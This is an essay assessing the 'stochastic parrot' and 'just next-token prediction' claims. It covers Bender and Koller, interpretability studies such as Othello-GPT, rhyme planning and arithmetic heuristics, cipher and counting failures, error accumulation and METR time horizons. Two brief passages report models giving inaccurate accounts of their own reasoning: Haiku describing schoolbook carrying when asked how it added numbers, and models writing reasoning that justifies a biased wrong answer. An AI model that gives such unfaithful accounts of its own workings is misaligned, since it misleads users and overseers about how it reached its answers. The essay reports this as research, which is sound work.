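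This objection to Bender and Koller is partly misdirected. Piantadosi and Hill describe them as assuming that meaning is reference, but Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, and they allow for intents about imaginary things, such as an accordion that doesn't exist. Piantadosi and Hill's stronger point is that a system that connects "stamp" with "letter", "payment" and "delivery" in the right ways has already learned much of what people know when they know the word.

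Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations between words are not enough, because many different networks of concepts can be coherent and something has to determine which one fits our world. If "left" and "right" swapped meanings, for example, nearly everything people write with them would still be coherent, but it would describe the mirror image of our world. A model could reason perfectly about left and right turns in a text and still have nothing that determines which direction each word refers to.

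Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny the premise that training text is only form. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. All Luke has heard about Peano is this one claim, which is true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too, provided that the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, since membership might require an intention to use words as other people do.

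Their argument is convincing, but it is compatible with Bender and Koller's conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen say they are asking whether a model's words refer, not whether the model has learned what those words refer to. On this view, the word "stick" in O's messages could refer to sticks, and O still might have nothing useful to tell A.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a word's history. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning gave the state that job. Some brain cells represent edges, for example, because they respond to edges and evolution selected them for doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that certain language models can meet these conditions, particularly those trained on human preferences. If raters reward true statements about Paris,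 training may favour internal states because they carry information about the city. The argument implies that such models have learned from more than form, but it doesn't show that every model trained on ratings has states of this kind. Nor do they claim that any model understands what it writes.

### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller agree that a system might learn meaning from data that contain more than form, such as photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, and even reading tests in which people have marked how two pieces of text are related. Many current models have been trained with such data. Models trained on captioned images receive words paired with pictures of what they describe. Models that run code during training receive the results, which were missing from the Java example. When developers reward correct answers in mathematics, the reward depends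 on facts about numbers, and Bender and Koller counted arithmetic as an external world. Cheng and Cotterell add that human ratings contain a signal about whether communication succeeded.

So even if Bender and Koller's argument is sound, it doesn't apply to most of the chatbots that people now call stochastic parrots. That doesn't mean these chatbots have learned meaning. Bender and Koller describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT did surprisingly well after further training. When other researchers removed the verbal cues to the right answers, BERT's score fell to chance. Extra data make it possible for a model to learn meaning, but the model can still rely on cues like these instead.

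Training on images may also matter less than it seems to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about things.

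In her 2025 interview in *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender still described the training data of language models as containing only form. That is true of pretraining on text, but not of training with images, program outputs or ratings. In her encyclopedia-style article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she lists language models among machines for generating synthetic media and objects to the search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. She says that researchers have passed off huge datasets and varied collections of tests as evidence of such generality. She doesn't object to testing a system on data that its developers held back, or to using one type of algorithm for many tasks. Her criticism of the search for generality doesn't depend on whether form can teach meaning, and researchers could answer it with better tests.

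### Understanding without consequences

Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". A model's behaviour can therefore test their argument, but only if someone says in advance which test is sensitive enough. Otherwise, whenever a model passes, a defender of the argument can say that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

Some models learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these models became as accurate as models trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

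A defender of the argument can give either response. If accurate translation would count against the argument, a good enough translator could refute it, as GPT-3 refuted the claim about arithmetic. If it would not count, a defender can say the same about the catapult, the bear and any other task. The argument might still be right about what understanding is, but it would give no reason to expect a text-only model to translate badly, give A useless advice or get the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong.

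## What the phrases imply about the inside of a model, and what has been found there

When people use "stochastic parrot" or "just next-token prediction" to describe the inside of a language model, they mean that the model has learned only which tokens tend to go together, and doesn't represent what the text is about or plan beyond the next token. Researchers have tested this claim by looking inside models.

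Everything a model learns comes from regularities in its training data, so if "which tokens go together" covers any use of those regularities, no discovery could refute the claim. To be testable, the claim must mean that the model relies on which tokens occur near which others, as an n-gram model does, and not on the state of whatever the tokens describe.

A world model is an internal representation of how some domain is arranged or changes, which the system uses to produce its output. A model could also do well with neither a world model nor simple token statistics, by using many narrow rules. To find your way around a house in the dark, for example, you might know the floor plan, or you might have memorized directions such as "from the kitchen, the bathroom is the second door on the left". With enough directions you would never get lost. But if a door is locked, or somebody asks which rooms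 share a wall with the bathroom, the floor plan still helps and the directions mostly don't.

To show that a system has a world model, researchers should find a representation that matches the state of the domain, whichever tokens led to that state, and show that the system uses it. They should also show that the system can use the same representation for tasks it wasn't trained on. A collection of narrow rules might partly pass the first two tests, but it would probably do badly on the new tasks.

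### Probing and intervention

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recover some fact from these numbers. To find out whether a model tracks the white queen in a chess game, for example, they could run the model on thousands of games, record the activations after each move, and train a probe to name the queen's square. If the probe also works on new games, the activations contain information about where the queen is. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

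A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. You can tell roughly how hard a car's engine has been working by touching the bonnet, but cooling the bonnet won't slow the car. A powerful nonlinear probe might also learn to calculate the queen's square itself from activations that merely record the moves so far. Researchers therefore run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

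To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations so that the probe would report the queen on another square, then look at the model's next prediction. If the model now predicts moves that would be legal with the queen on the new square, it was using the representation they changed.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. In Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only the names of the squares where players had put their discs, not the board or the rules, and it was not rewarded for winning.

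After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had only memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

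Nonlinear probes could predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never have produced the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned what to predict on those boards by remembering games in which they occurred.

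Linear probes had failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that they failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which changes with every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could flip a disc just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

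They also found that the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the represented board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, so the model seems to use more than one method.

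In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout, and found that the models represented it in very similar ways.

These experiments refute the general premise that a system trained only to predict tokens can't represent the state of what the tokens describe and use it. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots do this. The moves in an Othello game determine the board, and the model was trained on 20 million games and had nothing else to learn. Ordinary text describes the world incompletely and sometimes wrongly, and a model trained on it has to learn about far more than one game.

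### Why good prediction can require tracking a hidden state

There is a more general reason to expect next-token training to produce such representations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a process that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit.

If you start reading at an unknown point in the cycle and see "01", the random digit must come next. If you see "10", there are two equally likely possibilities: either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed. In both cases, the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1. But after "01", the digit after next must be 0, while after "10" it has a probability of 0.75 of being 1. If you remembered only the probabilities for the next digit, you would make worse predictions one step later. To predict as well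 as possible, you have to keep track of how likely you are to be at each point in the cycle. Mathematicians call this set of probabilities a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply actual beliefs.

This argument applies most clearly to a predictor that keeps a running summary and can't look back. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues tested whether the argument also holds for transformers. They trained small transformers on text from processes with three to five hidden states, calculated the correct belief state for each input, and used linear regression to look for those belief states in the activations.

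For one process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression found nearly the same fractal in the model's 64 activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed, so the regression doesn't produce a fractal from just any data.

Another process prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. A model that represented only the next token could treat those states as identical. The distances between states in this model's activations closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and matched the differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the activations contained information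 about later tokens.

The theory gives a good reason to expect that models learn to track hidden states, but the experiments tested only part of it. Shai and colleagues found the belief states using linear regression, a kind of probe, and acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use them. Their processes also had only two or three distinct tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a modern language model. A model of ordinary text couldn't have room for every belief state, so it would have to compress them, and these experiments don't show what it would leave out.

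### Rhymes and line breaks

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognizable, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The researchers traced how features influenced one another in the approximation, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

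In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. If the model had no plan beyond the next token, these features should have become active only when it reached the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

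They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The line usually made sense with its new ending. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model originally wrote about a "peaceful night", but with "green" activated it described a meadow. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at the other tokens they tried.

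This refutes the claim that language models never plan beyond the next token, but it doesn't show how often they plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have been improvising, or their method may have missed the plan. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are from these successes. The plans were also only one line long, so we can infer little from them about whether a model plans an essay.

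*What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits that parallel the ones in Haiku. The paper also mentions an older kind of evidence. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes out reasoning that justifies that answer, so the answer must have affected the reasoning before the model stated it. This seems to be weaker evidence of planning than the rhyme experiment, because the bias in the prompt could influence each sentence of the reasoning separately, without the model having settled on an answer in advance.

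Haiku also tracks how many characters are in a line of text, although the tokens it receives don't come with character counts. Many emails, court rulings and pieces of code have lines of a fixed width. To predict where one of these lines will break, a model has to work out the line width, how many characters the current line already has, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", is too long to fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break.

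A probe can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of how a model represents something. A linear probe recovered the number of characters in a line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the model represents the counts along a curve that twists through six dimensions, not as a single quantity that rises with each character. Parts of the model rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. The researchers had begun with simple probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

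Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model predicted a line break by replacing its representation of 42 characters with its representation of other counts. Removing the six dimensions made its predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

Their explanation also led them to a mistake the model makes. The parts of the model that look back to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which programming tools use to mark a position in a record of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium, the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or to separating pieces of text.

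Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, which is why Alexander used this study in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The model does it by using a representation of the page's layout, not by counting how often a line break follows a given word. That representation is at most a very limited world model. There is some evidence that the mechanism is useful for more than one task. It works for many different line widths, and "@@" also distorted the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly to compare two lengths.

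### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Deflationists have better evidence from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for the method that four models use for problems such as 226 − 68, when each number is a single token and the model has to answer immediately. The study used Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, without training them further on arithmetic.

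They first replaced each component's activations, one component at a time, with its activations from a different problem to find which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems that it got right. Within these, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers. The researchers then compared when each neuron was active against a set of simple rules, and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose answers are between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to a feature of one number, such as whether it is even. Each neuron makes the right answer, 158, only slightly more likely, but their combined effect is enough for the model to produce it.

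Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. The model therefore uses these rules, and they aren't just patterns the researchers found in its activity.

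Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. They acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. An overlap of just over 60% was also enough to match a neuron to a rule, so the match didn't have to be very close. The experiments tested answers given in a single step, so they don't show how a model multiplies when it can write out its working.

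Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One set of features gives an approximate sum, near 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to give the last digit, 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its response described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, so its account is poor evidence of how it adds.

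These findings support the claim that models can give right answers without the general procedure a person would use, but not the claim that they only know which tokens go together. A rule about last digits applies to every pair of numbers with those last digits, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. Narrow rules can also combine to give an exact answer. If one rule places the answer between 88 and 97 and another gives its last digit as 5, the answer must be 95. But each rule works only within its own range, so a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help multiply two eight-digit numbers.

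Some of the rules are also used outside explicit addition problems. Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active just before the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The citation contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959, so the model must have connected the volume number with what it had learned about the journal. Using the same piece of arithmetic for a different task is part of what we would expect from a general ability, although this piece is only one entry in an addition table.

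### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test for a world model by looking at what a system learns from a small amount of new data. The paper defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In Othello, the inputs are lists of moves and the states are board positions. Different lists can lead to the same position.

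To apply their test, researchers invent a task that depends only on the state, such as giving each board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the model on a few examples, have it label new inputs, and repeat this with many sets of labels. In the simplest version, they then calculate two quantities:

respecting state = how often two inputs in the same state get the same label

distinguishing state = 1 − how often two inputs in different states get the same label

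A model that gives every input the same label scores a perfect 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing state, so the test needs both scores. The test has an advantage over probing, because a probe might recover several descriptions of the state without showing which one the model relies on when it learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's laws from the orbits, it should have easily worked out the remaining forces. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers looked for the formula that best described them, they found a law of gravity that made no sense, and different laws for different parts of the data. They concluded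 that the model had learned separate rules for particular tasks rather than one law that explained them all.

One objection, that the training didn't require the model to learn about force, explains at most part of the result. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was simple, and Kepler had predicted such orbits very accurately long before Newton explained them. Next-token training rewards a model for tracking a quantity only if doing so improves its predictions. But the model also did badly on the researchers' more general test, which used tasks that depended on the planets' positions, velocities and masses, even though position and velocity matter for predicting an orbit.

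This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a world model that a system can use for other tasks. But the model was trained only on orbits, so this isn't evidence about a chatbot that was also trained on physics textbooks. The test also requires researchers to specify the possible states in advance, which is easy for planets and board games but extremely hard for most of what people write about.

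The same test gave a less favourable view of Othello models than the earlier experiments did. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models on new tasks, the models tended to generalize according to which moves were legal rather than the whole board, so they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. This result is compatible with the interventions by Li and Nanda and their colleagues, which showed that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves. A model can use that representation to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something else.

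Whether Othello-GPT has a world model therefore depends on how much the term requires. It has learned more than which moves tend to follow which, because it tracks the board and can predict legal moves even on boards that no game could reach. But if a world model also has to be what the system relies on when it learns a new task, no experiment has shown that Othello-GPT has one, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that models of its kind do not.

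## Limits predicted from the training objective

Researchers can also test claims about next-token prediction without looking inside a model, by working out which mistakes this training should cause and then checking whether the model makes them. People who say "it just predicts the next token" rarely check, but researchers who have checked have found some of the predicted mistakes.

### From the training task to the mistakes

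The best example is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), where "autoregression" means next-word prediction. The paper uses a method from biology, which is to infer a creature's likely abilities and weaknesses from the problem it had to solve. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to have good spatial memory. In experiments, it does better than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds. Adaptations to an old problem can also cause trouble in a new situation. Our ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs, which is one reason people get lower back pain.

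A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this. A model should do better on tasks that are common in its training text than on equally complex tasks that are rare. It should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. It should also do better when the input is probable, though the input's probability should matter less than the answer's.

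The prediction about answers is the least obvious. The argument for it uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence about building a bridge that ends "of their bjy". If it had mastered the cipher, P(input | output) would be zero for every word except "owl", so it would choose "owl" however strange the word was in that context. But suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 that "own" could have produced "bjy". If "own" has a probability of 0.5 in this context and "owl" has a probability of 0.0001, the formula gives 0.0005 for "own" and about 0.0001 for "owl". The model would then give the wrong answer about five times the probability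 of the right one, although it has learned the cipher almost perfectly. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if the models calculated these two factors separately, not that they actually do.

### What happened with the ciphers

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words, and then shuffled the words of those versions to make them less probable still. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When the researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence, as in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 gave the more plausible word more often than the right one.

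A task's frequency had an even larger effect. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use in online forums to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. It was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could shift letters by one place and by three could probably also shift them by two. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known quotation instead of the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the beginning of "To be or not to be".

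Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. This gap probably isn't just due to reversal being harder, since GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well into ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web pages mention about equally often.

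These results could easily have gone the other way, so the argument passes the prediction test. But GPT-4 was better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which doesn't fit the argument very well because rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample, which is plausible but hard to check.

The predictions are also more modest than the ones people usually draw from "just next-token prediction". McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible. A model that decodes a rare cipher therefore doesn't refute their claim, but a model that makes many mistakes, equally often on common and rare ciphers, would.

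The effect of the answer's probability seems to come from the training objective, which rewards a model for favouring probable text. It also depends on the model being an imperfect learner, since a model that had completely mastered the cipher would not need the answer's probability. The effect of a task's frequency comes more from the data. Most learners do better at what they have practised. Most people, for example, can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. If all 25 shifts were equally common on the web, next-token training would presumably teach them about equally well.

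A larger model didn't remove either effect. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of rot-13 messages and none with any other shift. GPT-4 did much better, but both models did best on common cases. The 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

### Reasoning models

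In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. If the mistakes came from next-token prediction, training on a different objective should make them less common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the mistakes were less common in o1, though the reduction was not equal for both kinds.

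The effect of a task's frequency almost disappeared for o1 on the original tests. GPT-4 had correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%. The tests might have become too easy to show a difference, so the researchers made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, although it got nearly all of both right.

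The answer's probability still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability may influence each word o1 writes while reasoning, or which line of reasoning it settles on. Either way, a model could avoid the problem by writing and running a short program to shift the letters, which would give "owl" whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

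Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence about current models is indirect. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to automatically write better instructions, and reports that the method improved decoding most for the less common shifts. This may be because the instructions covered what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The models probably already had much of what they needed to decode these shifts, but the study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

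McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the right answer was a common number, such as 30, than when it was a rarer one, such as 29. More recently, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string and found the length up to which each model was usually exactly right. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Past each model's limit, answers that were wrong by more than ten tended to be round numbers, whatever the true count was.

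We would expect this from McCoy's argument, because round numbers are common in text. But people also give round numbers when they guess, and Dai and Fan weren't testing McCoy's explanation. Some of the other mistakes don't fit it. Of the 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, which makes them no rounder than the right answers.

Reasoning didn't help much with counting either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in how far they could count was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They attribute this to models' difficulty in tracking their position in a row of identical items, which makes notes about a running total of little use. This limit may come from the architecture rather than the training objective, since other researchers have found that long runs of repeated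 tokens disrupt how transformers process text.

### Do errors accumulate?

Another argument from next-token prediction leads to a much stronger conclusion. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, attribute versions of it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and several earlier researchers. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability e at each token, and a single mistake ruins the answer. Then:

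probability that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. For any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

The formula only requires the error rate to stay the same for as long as the model has made no mistakes. By the chain rule, the probability of a perfect answer depends only on how likely each token is to be right when all the earlier ones are right, so what happens after the first mistake makes no difference. The common objection that the formula assumes independent errors, when one mistake often leads to another, is therefore not quite right.

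There is evidence that it doesn't stay the same. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examines tasks in which a model repeats a simple operation many times. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short sequences, then fell to zero around a certain length, much more suddenly than the formula predicts. On tasks like these, the formula underestimates accuracy for short answers and overestimates it for long ones.

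Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula is too pessimistic. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the others became easier to predict as the text went on. If only 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can go wrong, each with probability 0.01, the answer is right 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 can go wrong.

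But this improvement comes entirely from assuming that the other 900 tokens are never wrong, which reduces the average error rate to 0.001. If the average were still 0.01, each of the 100 difficult tokens would be wrong 10% of the time. The whole answer would then be right only 0.003% of the time, so concentrating the same number of errors in fewer tokens doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

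The weakest assumption is that one mistake ruins the answer. There are many good ways to write an essay or a program, so an unexpected word usually isn't a mistake. A model can also correct real mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that another program could check the model's work and send it back to try again. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each token and writes a 1,000-token answer in ten steps of 100 tokens. It will get each step right 37% of the time. With the same error rate and a reliable checker that allows up to ten attempts at each step, it will complete each step 99% of the time and the whole answer about 90% of the time, writing fewer than 3,000 tokens on average.

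During pretraining, a model continues text that people wrote, but when it answers a question it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect of this difference in older models and concluded that errors accumulate. Without a reliable way to check their work, models often don't recover from these mistakes. Reliable checkers exist for some tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

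*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the more mistakes a model has made earlier in a long answer, the more likely it is to get a later part wrong. This was true of reasoning models too, and asking a model to reason step by step made no difference. The models were more robust when they wrote code. Some of this pattern may arise simply because a problem that is difficult for a model tends to lead to mistakes both early and late in the answer.

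The limit in LeCun's argument therefore comes from producing an answer in many steps without being able to correct mistakes, not from the training objective. A person copying out a very long number under those conditions would face the same limit. Better training can lower the error rate, and post-training can teach a model to check its work, but neither guarantees that a model will detect a particular mistake.

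### Time horizons as a test

Measurements by the research organization METR provide a rough test of the argument. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 270 times GPT-4's horizon.

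This is hard to reconcile with the view that accumulating errors prevent next-token predictors from doing long tasks. Under the formula, a model that writes 100,000 tokens during a task has a 50% chance of success only if it makes about one mistake in every 144,000 tokens. It seems more likely that current models make mistakes more often than that and correct many of them.

The formula could still be right if e has fallen a great deal, and the time horizons don't rule that out. But if e can keep falling as models improve, we can't use the formula to predict which tasks will remain out of reach, and the argument was supposed to show that some would.

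These measurements have limitations. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so we know only that the latest horizon is long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall increase. The horizons also measure human working time rather than tokens, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where a model can often test its code by running it.

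Succeeding half of the time is also a low standard. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about five hours, and 99% reliable only on those of up to about 14 minutes. People who worry about accumulating errors are right that long tasks demand very low error rates, but any who concluded that models couldn't get better at such tasks were wrong.

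A model may also fail at long tasks because it loses track of what has happened so far. Dai and Fan found that models that could count further tended to have longer METR time horizons, after controlling for general capability. They only hypothesize that the same ability underlies both, since a correlation can't establish it.

### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the argument about accumulating errors misses a more serious problem, which is that next-token training can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place. They describe a task on which this happens. The argument about accumulating errors assumes that a model has already learned to predict each token well, and concerns what happens when it writes many of them.

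The model has to find a route through a simple network of numbered points. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. Suppose one path runs 7, 12, 40, 3 and another runs 7, 25, 8, 61. The model receives a jumbled list of the links between neighbouring points and must get from 7 to 61. It should answer "7, 25, 8, 61". The easy way is to begin at 61 and follow the links backwards, since only one route leads back to 7.

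Next-token training makes this method hard to learn. When the model is trained to predict the third number, it is given the correct second number, 25. It can then find 8 by looking for the link that leads on from 25, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Only the choice between 12 and 25 requires the model to look ahead. Once the model has learned the shortcut for the other numbers, it can learn the backwards method only from this choice. But that method works only if the model gets every step right, so learning even most of the steps doesn't lower the loss.

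In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 examples learned to reproduce all of them. On new networks of the same shape, they chose the right path no more often than chance, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth with five. This happened with GPT-2 Large, a small transformer, and Mamba, a model of a different design. When given a randomly chosen second number, the models nearly always followed the path containing that number to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

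Two changes in training helped. In one, the researchers hid the earlier numbers of the answer so that the models couldn't use the shortcut. Most versions of the task then became too hard for the models to learn, but they learned to find the path on some of the easier ones. In the other, the researchers had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. This greatly improved accuracy, and even small models trained from scratch could then solve the task.

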